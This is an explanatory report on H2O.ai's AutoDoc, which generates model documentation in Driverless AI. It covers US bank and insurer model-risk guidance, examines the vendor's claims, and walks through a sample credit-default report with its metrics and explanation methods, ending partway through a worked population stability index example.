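# H2O.ai's AutoDoc: Automated Model Documentation for Banks and Insurers

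## What AutoDoc is and what bank supervisors expect of model documentation

AutoDoc is a feature of Driverless AI, a commercial program from H2O.ai that builds predictive models automatically, mainly from tables of data. For each model, AutoDoc generates an editable report on the data, methods and results. H2O.ai has presented it to banks and insurers as a way to help meet regulators' expectations for documentation. For US banks, the best-known statement of those expectations was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing models, which US agencies replaced in April 2026.

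Suppose two analysts at a bank build a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. Before the bank uses it to turn anyone down, a credit committee has to approve it and a reviewer from another department has to examine it. A government examiner may ask about it later. None of these people built the model, and they will learn much of what they know about it from a document.

The analysts start with a table of past loans, one row per loan, each marked as repaid or defaulted. The model's input variables, called features, can be original columns, such as the applicant's income, or values computed from them, such as the loan amount divided by income. The analysts fit the model on one part of the table, the training data, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions close to the recorded outcomes. A flexible model can match those rows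 almost perfectly by memorising chance details that don't help it predict outcomes for new applicants. So the analysts hold back other rows, the validation data, and compare candidate models on those.

When analysts choose the model with the best validation score, that score tends to overstate the model's performance. Suppose 200 candidates are equally good, and their validation scores differ only through independent random noise. The best score will then be, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations of that noise above the candidate's true level. The effect is smaller for real candidates because they are scored on the same validation rows, so their errors are correlated. An unbiased estimate needs test data, which are rows that the analysts used neither to fit the model nor to choose it.

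The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached in full to the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 letter, warns that results on held-out data do not replace back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used in development. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For example, if a model is developed on loans from five years without a recession, testing it on a random tenth of those loans, held out from development, does not show how it would perform in a recession.

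Bankers also use "validation" to mean independent validation, a review of the model's design, data and results by qualified people who can judge it objectively. A model can score well on its validation data before this review has begun, so a reader who confuses the two meanings will think a new model has been examined far more thoroughly than it has been.

Driverless AI automates most of the analysts' part. The *H2O Driverless AI Release Notes* describe it as a program that reads tabular data and automates feature creation, model tuning, checks against overfitting (the memorising described above) and deployment. H2O.ai lists probability of default among the intended uses. One run, from loading the data to the final model, is called an experiment. Analysts who chose every feature by hand could explain their choices from memory, but after an experiment the details of what the program tried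 and kept are in its records. AutoDoc turns those records into a document.

### Release history and current status

H2O.ai introduced the report in version 1.2.0 of Driverless AI, in June 2018, as PDF and Markdown files (Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks). Version 1.5.0, in January 2019, replaced PDF with Microsoft Word. This was an improvement for banks, since staff can correct and extend a Word file directly. The name AutoReport also appears in the program and refers to the same document.

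According to H2O.ai's *Introduction to H2O AutoDoc*, the company released the first stable version (1.0.1) of standalone AutoDoc, a Python package for models built outside Driverless AI, on July 30, 2020. This version documented models from H2O-3, the company's machine-learning platform. Support for scikit-learn, a widely used free Python library, followed on August 27. The last version listed is 1.0.5, released on February 28, 2022, which added support for H2O-3 version 3.34.0.3.

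The feature inside Driverless AI has been updated more steadily, though most of the changes were minor. H2O.ai's *Change Log* (2024) records a repaired warning message in the Word report in August 2023 and, in September 2024, the option of loading custom templates from Amazon's S3 storage. A template is the document layout, with fixed text and placeholders that AutoDoc fills from an experiment. Another repair in August 2023 fixed the report's count of original columns, which could fail to match the training data when users dropped columns before an experiment. A reader could have found that error only by checking the data.

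AutoDoc remains a supported feature of Driverless AI. The *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes* (2026), dated November 15, 2026, list Driverless AI 2.5.2 as the new default version on H2O.ai's cloud service and add an experimental build for ARM64 processors that supports AutoDoc. H2O.ai will support that cloud release until November 15, 2027. The standalone AutoDoc package looks closer to dormant. By October 2026 H2O.ai was offering H2O-3 version 3.48.0.1, well past the last version mentioned in the package's release history, so a team that depends on the package should first test it with the software the team currently uses.

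### What SR 11-7 asked banks to document

On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve sent supervisory letter SR 11-7 to its regional Reserve Banks and the firms they supervise. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2011-12. The guidance covered model risk, the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. A model can be wrong because of an error in its data, mathematics or code. A sound model can also cause harm if a bank misuses it, for instance by using a model of car loan defaults to predict mortgage defaults.

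Documentation requests run through the whole 2011 text. Those on model development cover six subjects, set out here with illustrations from the loan example.

| Subject | What the agencies wanted on record | For the default model, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | A clear statement of intended use, made at the start | The model ranks applicants for personal loans; it does not set the bank's loss reserves |
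| Theory | The design and logic, generally with support from published research and sound industry practice | Why debt relative to income should bear on default |
| Data | An assessment of quality and relevance, with a justification for any proxy | The bank knows repayment outcomes only for people it approved, and the model will also score people it would have rejected |
| Methods | The mathematical specification and approximations, with their merits and limitations | Why the analysts accepted a method that predicts better but is harder to explain |
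| Testing | The test plans, the results with commentary, and the situations where the model does badly | Performance on self-employed applicants and on extreme incomes |
| Judgmental adjustments | Any change that people make to the statistical output, and a systematic basis for it | Staff raise the predicted risk in a town whose main employer has closed |

Very little of this documentation can be produced by printing out numbers. An experiment can supply the test results and the list of settings, but someone at the bank has to judge from its lending history whether approved borrowers are a fair guide to rejected ones.

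Section VI of the guidance has a passage on documentation that begins, "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective." The agencies say the documents should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. A hundred pages of charts that only the two analysts can interpret would not meet that standard.

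In the same passage, the Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged that documentation takes time and that the people who know a model well may not see the point of writing it. They therefore told banks to give developers incentives to document models properly and to keep the documents current as the models change. They also said banks could benefit from advances in electronic documentation. A tool like AutoDoc fits that suggestion because it is meant to reduce the time spent writing.

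The agencies also expected documentation from people other than the developers. Those who monitored a model or benchmarked it against alternatives were to document that work, and decision makers were to record the information that led them to select the model. Validators had to write reports with an executive summary, the major limitations and any weaknesses they had found. A bank that bought a model from a vendor needed enough documentation of the vendor's approach to validate the model. A report on one experiment is part of the developers' documentation, and most of the other documentation does not exist yet when the experiment ends.

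### Effective challenge

The agencies called "effective challenge" a guiding principle of the 2011 guidance. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the loan example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the product has the wrong incentives. One who cannot follow the statistics will miss the errors. A skilled, disinterested reviewer whom the lending division is free to ignore will find the errors but be unable to get them fixed.

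According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it is found valid. Developers can do some of the validation work where they are best placed to do it, provided that an independent party critically reviews that work and carries out additional checks.

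Complaints from the model's users are a poor substitute because, according to the 2011 guidance, users seldom question a result that favours them. A sales manager, for example, will protest if the default model rejects too many applicants but not if it approves too many.

Documentation makes the challenge possible, since a reviewer cannot dispute an assumption that nobody wrote down. But it does not give the reviewer the independence or authority that the challenge also requires. This is the main reason to keep a generated report separate from an independent validation, in which the reviewer treats the report as evidence to challenge.

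### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In its bulletin, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, the kind of model in the loan example.

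The passage on documentation has been cut to two sentences. The first reads: "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management." The second lists continuity of operations, the tracking of recommendations and the repair of faulty models as benefits. The passage no longer includes the standard about unfamiliar readers or the advice on incentives for developers.

In the part of SR 26-2 on validation, the agencies still describe assessing and documenting the model's design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data, as well as its construction and the tests that developers ran. They also kept effective challenge, which they describe in much the same way, as needing expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. They added that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of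 the review, not on how the bank is organised. The reviewer of the default model therefore needs nearly the same information as before. But SR 26-2 leaves out most of the earlier detailed description of what a good file contains, so each bank now has to settle that in its own policies.

SR 26-2 also has a narrower audience. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banking organisations with over $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is addressed to every institution the FDIC supervises.

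SR 26-2 defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The principles cover AI models, except for generative AI, which produces new content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies excluded both as too new and fast-changing. A default model from Driverless AI is plainly covered because it estimates a probability from a table of data.

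Since August 2023, according to the *Change Log*, Driverless AI users have had the option to request summaries of an experiment from a GPT model. This feature is generative AI, which is outside the scope of SR 26-2, so the choice of controls is left to the bank's own risk management. That would apply to the summary tool even if the bank pasted its output into the file of a model that SR 26-2 covers.

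The largest change is in the consequences of not following the guidance. In 2011 the agencies told all banks to confirm that their practices conformed to it. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and its partners wrote that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. A thin report on the default model is therefore not a violation in itself, but if the model later causes serious losses or unlawful lending decisions, the bank will have little evidence that it managed the risk.

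### AI examinations since April 2026

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI but promised to return to it. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future". OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists no such request. An interagency request would probably appear in the OCC's bulletins, since a 2021 request on models for detecting money laundering did.

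By June 12, supervisors had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed a Reuters story. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state regulators published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which must be far below the $30 billion mark. A small bank outside the main audience of SR 26-2 may therefore still face detailed questions about AI. By October, six people familiar with the matter had described a wider regulatory effort to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

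The OCC then issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. Since an executive order published in October, the US government has called artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and "Documentation & Auditability" is one of its sixteen components. But the OCC (2026) explained in a footnote that Bulletin 2026-13 still supplies the principles for models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework better suits generative and agentic systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster found no new enforceable standards for banks in the framework (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). For the default model, the April guidance therefore remains the main federal text on model risk.

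## What H2O.ai told banks and insurers

H2O.ai sold AutoDoc mainly as a way to save time. Once the two analysts in the loan example have a working default model, they still have to write down where the data came from, which other models they tried and how well the chosen one did. In *Use cases*, an undated page of AutoDoc's documentation, H2O.ai says this work takes several days per model and calls it tedious for data scientists and wasteful for their employers. On the product page *H2O AutoDoc*, also undated, the company offers "comprehensive, high quality model documentation in minutes".

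Nikhil Shekhar, a machine-learning engineer at H2O.ai, gave the fullest version of the argument in a webinar on June 18, 2020. Shekhar (2020), in *Automatic Model Documentation with H2O*, said that teams within one company use different templates, so their documents do not match. Writers also leave things out, especially when the final model is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The document may then describe only a couple of them. People make mistakes too, so a draft goes through several rounds of internal review. Shekhar added that some companies have to document models they have already been using for ten years.

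An undated product brief, *H2O Driverless AI*, similarly says that the program records and summarises the workflow, which leaves data scientists more time for data science. The brief is a sales document and should be read as one. It says that built-in guardrails "ensure that models don't overfit the data", which no software can guarantee, so the analysts should not copy that sentence into their own report.

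Sources outside H2O.ai also support the complaint about poor documentation. The consultancy PwC found that financial firms tend to under-invest in complete, accurate and up-to-date model documentation. *Driving value into the model validation process using automated machine learning*, from H2O.ai's competitor DataRobot, cites a McKinsey survey of leading financial institutions in which 76% of respondents named incomplete or poor documentation as the largest barrier to their validation timelines. PwC and DataRobot both sell help with this problem, so they have an interest in reporting it, but the survey respondents worked at the institutions that had it.

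The comparison of days with minutes is weaker because the days cover collecting the information and writing the whole document, while the minutes cover only generating a file. If analysts then spend two days correcting and completing the file, those days should be added to the minutes.

Automation also changes the kind of error a reviewer should expect. Software will not mistype a setting it copies from an experiment, and it can describe twenty models in an ensemble as easily as two. But one bug can put the same mistake into many reports. This could have happened with the wrong column counts that H2O.ai fixed in August 2023.

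### Gill's 2019 blog post

H2O.ai was more cautious about legal compliance, at least at first. In *Toward AutoML for Regulated Industry with H2O Driverless AI* (July 8, 2019), Navdeep Gill, an engineering manager at the company, asked whether financial firms could get the benefits of automated modelling under their regulations. Gill wrote that H2O.ai "cannot provide compliance advice" but thought the answer was "likely" yes. The company's interpretability team had put a similar disclaimer on a March 2019 presentation, *Beyond Reason Codes*.

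Gill named SR 11-7 and two US statutes: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports and their use. The agencies that replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance in April 2026 did not change either statute, because agencies cannot repeal an Act of Congress.

Most of the post is about restricting the models Driverless AI can build. By default the program combines several types of model, which Gill thought was probably undesirable when people have to interpret the result. Users can limit it to a single model. They can also set its interpretability control to 7 or higher, which imposes monotonicity constraints on XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees. For example, a constraint might prevent the predicted risk of default from falling as an applicant's debt grows. A one-click setting called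 "compliant" switches on many of these limits together, but the name does not mean that a model has been found to comply with the law.

I would expect these limits to have a price, though.

Gill started from the premise that automated modelling gains accuracy by trying more features and algorithms than people have time to try. Each restriction rules out some of these, and the post has no figures on how much accuracy remains. A bank could measure this by building models on the same data with and without the restrictions.

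The post also covers two legal needs that a model report alone cannot meet. The first is the adverse action notice, in which a lender that rejects an applicant has to give reasons specific to that person. Driverless AI estimates how much each feature moved the applicant's score, and the lender has to turn those estimates into reasons. The second need is a test for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral model has a worse effect on one group. H2O.ai was still preparing that test in July 2019, and the product brief lists it as available.

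Gill said users could edit AutoDoc's Word report directly or copy the pieces they needed into their own documentation template. A bank that copied pieces would get tables and charts from AutoDoc, but its own staff would still write the document.

### The claims in the 2020 webinar

Less than a year later, Shekhar went much further, saying that 95% of the document would be ready in the format the user wanted. He gave no measurement to support this figure and did not say whether it referred to pages, topics or hours of work.

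Suppose a bank's analysts take four days to produce a 100-page document. They spend one day assembling 95 pages of charts and tables, and three days writing the other five pages, which explain why the bank's past borrowers are a fair guide to future applicants. Software that produced the 95 pages instantly would write 95% of the document but save only 25% of the analysts' time.

Shekhar also said that companies could submit the report directly to most regulators in the US, India and parts of the Asia-Pacific region, such as Singapore, before putting a model into use. In SR 11-7, their guidance for US banks, the Federal Reserve and OCC instead made the model's owner within the bank responsible for ensuring that the model was validated and approved, and they wanted the bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict its use. The guidance's passage on documentation names supervisors as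 one of several groups that benefit from good documents, but it sets out no filing procedure. If analysts sent their report straight from Driverless AI to an examiner, they would skip the bank's own review.

A listener then asked how one generated document could meet every country's requirements. Shekhar replied that US regulatory authorities had proposed the format he had just shown. The documentation passage in SR 11-7 contains no such format, and the agencies wrote that details could vary from bank to bank. Four years before the webinar, the actuary Crompton (2016) wrote in *Effective Documentation in Model Risk Management* that the Federal Reserve gives no specific guidance on what effective documentation should look like. Shekhar had also said earlier in the session that there is usually no standard template. Perhaps he meant that H2O.ai had arranged its own template around subjects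 that SR 11-7 mentions, which would be a sensible design.

He also misdated the compliance requirements, placing their start at around 2019. SR 11-7 was issued in 2011, and one of its footnotes cites OCC guidance on model risk from May 2000.

He also said that users can change the template. He said H2O.ai had a slightly different one for Singapore and could easily add others. He called the standard template widely accepted in India, then said he did not think India had a template of its own. Custom templates are useful to a bank that works in several countries, because it can rearrange the headings and choose which charts appear. But changing the template cannot add information that the experiment never recorded, such as why a bank in Singapore wanted the model.

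On its *Credit risk scoring* page, H2O.ai makes lenders the narrower promise that every model comes with AutoDoc documentation "for model risk review". This fits the SR 11-7 process much better because the report goes to the bank's own reviewers.

### Insurers and their state regulators

H2O.ai pitches documentation to insurers together with explanations of individual predictions. *Personalized rate management* covers models that estimate what a policyholder's claims will cost, using signals such as how and when the person drives. In it, H2O.ai says that every rating change has to pass the insurer's actuaries, model risk staff and compliance staff, and that Driverless AI documents each model as it trains. The actuaries keep their generalised linear models, a long-established statistical method for setting rates, and decide what goes into the rate.

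*Claims management* makes the same promise about documentation for models that send low-risk claims to fast payment and suspect ones to an investigator. The model report is not meant for policyholders, but if the insurer denies a claim, the policyholder needs to know why. For this, H2O.ai offers reason codes, which are attached to each score and show the factors behind it.

Neither page mentions SR 11-7, which never covered most insurers. Crompton wrote that it applied to insurers that owned banks and to those designated as systemically important, though others were interested in it as a framework. States are the main regulators of US insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, a model bulletin for states to issue as their own.

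Each state decides whether to adopt the bulletin, which is not a model law or a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains. By April 2025, 24 states had adopted it, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, which found little sign of significant enforcement. Wisconsin's version, the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), follows the NAIC's wording closely.

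The NAIC expects each insurer to have a written program for using AI responsibly, with senior managers in charge of it. For predictive models, the insurer should address these items:

- an inventory of the models, with descriptions
- detailed documentation of how it develops and uses them
- a narrative of each model's goals and of how staff developed and validated it
- the methods it uses to find and correct errors and unfair discrimination

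During an investigation, a state can ask for much more about a particular model, including the origin and quality of its data and any analysis of bias. It can also ask for evidence on drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions diverge from those in its training data. A report written when the experiment ends cannot contain that evidence, because the insurer has not used the model yet.

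The inquiry may also cover the software supplier. The NAIC defines a third party as an outside organisation that provides services, data or other resources related to AI, which seems broad enough to include H2O.ai. If a third party developed a model "in whole or in part", the insurer should expect requests for its contract with the supplier and for records of the checks it made on that supplier. It is debatable how far this applies to a model that an insurer's own staff built with purchased software, so the insurer would do well to keep those records.

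The NAIC states in its bulletin that it does not aim to prescribe specific documentation, and that insurers may show compliance in other ways. Insurers can therefore use AutoDoc's layout, but the bulletin gives it no special standing.

Insurance pricing is closer than bank supervision to the direct submission Shekhar described. Insurers send filings to state regulators through a shared electronic system. According to an NAIC manual (2025), NAIC staff can review a model at a regulator's request, looking at its complexity and the state of the supporting documentation. In an appendix on rating models, the NAIC also wants insurers to point out key limitations and overrides so that readers know when a model does not work well. An insurer could attach a generated report to a filing, but its staff would still have to answer the regulators' list of questions.

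### Customer accounts and DataRobot's offer

No named bank or insurer appears to have publicly described using AutoDoc, and there appears to be no independent measurement of the time it saves. Shekhar said that H2O.ai built the feature because many customers wanted well-documented models, but he did not name any of them.

The named customers describe benefits other than automated documentation. In H2O.ai's case study *AI Improves Profitability at Paraguay Bank* (2020), a data scientist at Visión Banco said that building models had taken six months or more and now took less than a week. That comparison doesn't show how much time the bank spent on documents. In *Bringing explainable AI to underwriting at Jewelers Mutual*, a manager at the insurer praises the transparency and flexibility of H2O.ai's software. The account describes reason codes for underwriters but doesn't mention AutoDoc. Pratusevich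 (2023), in *AI in Insurance*, presents a talk by Rajesh Malla of the life insurer Resolution Life on using Driverless AI to sort claims. These accounts are evidence that financial firms use the program, but all three come from H2O.ai's own marketing.

DataRobot offers banks a similar report, which its *Automated documentation* describes as a paid add-on. The company has said that automation would cut the work from several weeks or even months to seconds, but it gave no measurement for that claim either. The instructions in DataRobot's *Model Compliance* say more cautiously that the report "can help" with SR 11-7. Blue italic text in the Word file marks what people still have to write and who should write it.

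## Generating a report and reading what it contains

By default, Driverless AI generates a report at the end of every experiment. Very wide data are an exception: according to *Expert configuration*, a page of H2O.ai's documentation, users have to request the report themselves if the data have more than 1,000 columns. Analysts may also want a second report with extra charts or in their bank's own layout. The whole procedure has five steps:

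1. Finish the experiment.
2. Choose the standard template, which comes with Driverless AI, or a custom one.
3. Set the options, which control what the report includes and how long the program can spend computing it.
4. Build the report and download it, normally as a Word file.
5. Edit the file.

The fourth step in *Using AutoDoc* is to open the finished experiment and click "Build AutoDoc", or "Download AutoDoc" if the program has already made a report. In *Tutorial 1A*, H2O.ai instead uses a web app, where users select an experiment, preview the settings and generate the report.

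The second and third steps often come before the first, because the main menu of report options is on the page where analysts set up an experiment. They have to select any extra charts for the automatic report before the run starts. Afterwards they can change the options and build a new report, either from the page for interpreting models or through the Python client, a code library that controls the program. With the Python client they can also select applicants by row number to have the report cover their predictions in detail.

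The interpretation page adds k-LIME, which fits simple linear formulas to the model's predictions, and a surrogate decision tree, a single tree that approximates the model. Both are easier to follow than the model itself, but where they approximate it poorly, their explanations will be wrong.

### Templates and placeholders

A custom template is a Word file in the bank's layout. H2O.ai sells these templates through its support team. An administrator can apply one to every experiment, or an analyst can use Python to choose one for a single report. According to the manual for version 1.9.3, in *Automated Model Documentation (AutoDoc)*, custom reports are specific to a version of Driverless AI. A bank should therefore retest its template after an upgrade.

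*AutoDoc Custom Template Placeholders* lists the placeholders that a template can use, which insert three kinds of content:

| Content | Example of a placeholder | What appears in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed text about Driverless AI | Methodology.DAI Preventing Overfit | A general explanation of how the program avoids overfitting |
| Text that depends on the experiment | Methodology.Assumptions | Assumptions and limitations, including whether the program found differences between the datasets |
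| Computed tables and plots | Final Model.DAI Final Model Performance Table | The final model's scores on the available measures |

Some placeholders include others, so a bank can insert the whole standard methodology section with one placeholder or put the section's parts under separate headings. Some placeholders stay empty unless the analysts have switched on the relevant calculation.

Reviewers need to distinguish general text from text about the specific model, because the general explanation of overfitting would be the same even if the model had overfitted badly. A template can also include published references for the algorithms, which partly provides the research support called for in SR 11-7. But those references can't explain why debt relative to income should be relevant to default.

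In *Automatic Model Documentation with H2O*, Shekhar said that the text is generated for each experiment and is not preset, which is true of many sentences. For example, the sentence on tuning names XGBoost and LightGBM (another algorithm that adds up decision trees) if the program tuned those two, and TensorFlow if it tuned only neural networks. But a method's appearance in the report does not prove that the experiment used it. H2O.ai's own sample report, *Driverless AI Experiment (2020)*, lists feature-building methods that the program "was able to explore", including five for text and two for dates, even though the training data contained only numbers and a yes/no outcome.

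### A credit-default report from start to finish

That sample resembles the loan example. Driverless AI 1.8.2 generated the sample in January 2020, after an experiment that took just under five minutes and predicted whether credit card customers would default the next month.

The report opens with an overview that gives the model's AUC (area under the curve) as 0.783 on validation data and 0.767 on test data. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong.

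The data overview gives the size of each file and summary statistics for each column. The training data has 16,784 rows, the validation data 2,387 and the test data 4,828. About 22% of the customers in the training data defaulted. The program also checks for shift, meaning a difference between the datasets, by training a model to predict which dataset a row came from. If the predictions are good, the datasets must differ.

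The check found no shift, probably because the three datasets came from one table split at random. Their row counts add up to 23,999, which is also the highest customer ID in the training data, and the training IDs average 11,984, almost exactly the middle of the range. If the split was random, the check shows that it worked, but not whether next year's customers will resemble these.

The methodology section begins with the assumption that the training data are representative of the data the model will score later. It then describes the stages of the experiment, with the time and number of models for each, and lists the settings. The time column setting, which is worth checking in any loan model, was off, so the program did not account for the order of events.

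Under validation strategy, the report identifies the data the program used to compare candidates, in this case a file the user supplied. Without one, the program can use cross-validation, in which it splits the training data into, say, five parts and holds out each part in turn while fitting on the other four.

The model tuning section has a table of the "top 10" candidates, supposedly ordered by high score and short training time, but it is not a reliable top ten. A more detailed table just below it includes a LightGBM model with an AUC of 0.780 and a training time of 1.77 seconds. That model scored higher and trained faster than the third-placed model in the first table, but the first table omits it, possibly because the detailed table includes models from a later stage. A reviewer who wants to know how close the candidates were would need to read both tables.

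In feature evolution, which comes next, a genetic algorithm repeatedly varies the better sets of features and scores the results. The program tried 427 engineered features (features computed from the original columns) over nine rounds, but the final model used none of them.

The feature transformations section therefore lists only original columns, 23 in total, with their importance relative to the top feature, PAY_0, which scores 1.0. PAY_2 is second at 0.341, and SEX is last at 0.0037. The table leaves out features below 0.003, so if the customer's sex had been slightly less important, the table would have omitted it even though the model still used it. Anyone checking a lending model for discrimination needs to know about such a feature, however small its importance. Analysts can set the threshold to zero to make sure it appears.

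#### Final and alternative models

The overview mentions "2 LightGBMModels", but the final model section lists their weights as 1.0 and 0.0, so the second model contributes nothing to the predictions.

The performance table gives each score with a standard deviation, which indicates how much the score might vary. For the AUC, the standard deviation is about 0.010 on validation data and 0.008 on test data. If the two errors are independent, the drop in AUC from 0.783 to 0.767 is only a little more than one standard deviation of the difference, so it could easily be chance.

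The same section has a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong classifications, for the test data:

| | Predicted to pay | Predicted to default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid | 3,094 | 633 |
| Defaulted | 462 | 639 |

The model missed 42% of the defaulters. It classified 3,733 of the 4,828 customers (77.3%) correctly, only six more customers than if it had predicted that everyone would pay. Yet the performance table gives the test accuracy as 81.2%.

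Both figures can be right if they were calculated with different cut-offs. The cut-off is the predicted risk above which a customer counts as a likely defaulter. The F1 score calculated from the validation matrix exactly matches the reported one, so the program probably set the matrix's cut-off to get a high F1, which requires catching defaulters without too many false alarms. Lower accuracy may be acceptable, because a missed defaulter usually costs a lender more than a false alarm. But a credit committee should not assume that the 81.2% and the 42% describe the same decisions. The bank will also have to choose its own cut-off.

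The alternative models section explains why other algorithms are not in the final model. XGBoost's trees and single decision trees did worse in tuning. Five others, including TensorFlow's neural networks, are marked "not evaluated due to experiment configuration", so the experiment gives no evidence that they would have done worse.

### Partial dependence and Shapley values

The last main section contains partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute a point on the plot for income, the program sets every applicant's income to, say, $30,000, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for $40,000 and so on. For feature *j* at value *v*, with *n* rows, the partial dependence is

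$$PD_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

where *f* is the model's prediction and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of row *i*.

The plots are a good way to catch strange behaviour, such as predicted risk that falls as debt rises. AutoDoc also extends them up to three standard deviations beyond the range of the training data, so readers can see what the model predicts for values it wasn't trained on.

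But the calculation can create applicants who could not exist, such as by giving a tiny income to someone with a huge mortgage. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If higher income lowers the predicted risk for half the applicants and raises it equally for the other half, the plot will be flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots would show both effects because they have a separate curve for each selected row.

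The credit sample has plots for only four of its 23 features because the calculation reached its 20-second limit. A reviewer who wanted to see the effect of age would have to ask for another report.

Shapley values instead divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20%. For one applicant, the predicted risk is 30% given only debt, 24% given only income, and 40% given both. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after income, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after debt, so its Shapley value is 7. The two values add up to the 20-point difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

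With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a group of features that does not include *j*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the features in *S*.

The example uses percentage points for simplicity. For a yes/no outcome, Driverless AI by default combines its models on the log-odds scale, according to *Using the config.toml File*, the settings file for version 2.5.2. The Shapley values and a constant for the average then add up to a score *x*, and the final probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A Shapley value of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the log-odds, not 0.5 or 50 percentage points to the probability. A large value also doesn't mean that the feature causes default,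 because Shapley values and partial dependence describe the model rather than the borrowers.

### Default settings

Most readers will see a report generated with the default settings, which determine much of its content. The values below are for version 1.10 and come from *AutoDoc Settings*.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of features listed | Up to 50 | Hides the rest of a longer list |
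| Minimum relative importance | 0.003 | Hides features with less influence |
| Time for partial dependence | 20 seconds | May leave many features without a plot |
| Shapley values | On | Shows how much features contribute to predictions |
| Permutation importance | Off | Would shuffle one feature at a time and measure how much the score falls |
| Prediction statistics | Off | Would summarise predictions in 20 groups, from lowest to highest |
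| Population stability index | Off | Would measure change in a distribution, using 10 groups |
| Full list of settings | Off | Lists only the settings that users have changed |

In the 2.x versions, *Mli_autodoc configuration* gives a longer limit of 45 seconds for partial dependence. The program also samples at most 10,000 rows and uses a fast approximation, which can run only some of the model's trees. The other defaults in the table are the same. Analysts can remove the time limit, and "monotonic_gbm", a ready-made configuration, removes it automatically.

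If the bank leaves the full settings list off, the report will omit any settings left at their defaults. That can make the experiment hard to repeat, because H2O.ai may change those defaults in a later version, as it did with the 20-second default. The bank should keep the version number with the report or switch the full list on.

The population stability index (PSI) is the most useful of the missing calculations for a bank that has newer data to compare with the old. It measures how far a distribution has moved between two datasets. The analysts divide the predicted risks, or a feature, into bins. If *e* is the expected share of rows in a bin and *a* is the actual share, then

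$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{\text{bins}}(a-e)\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

Suppose that 50% of past applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and that this year's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

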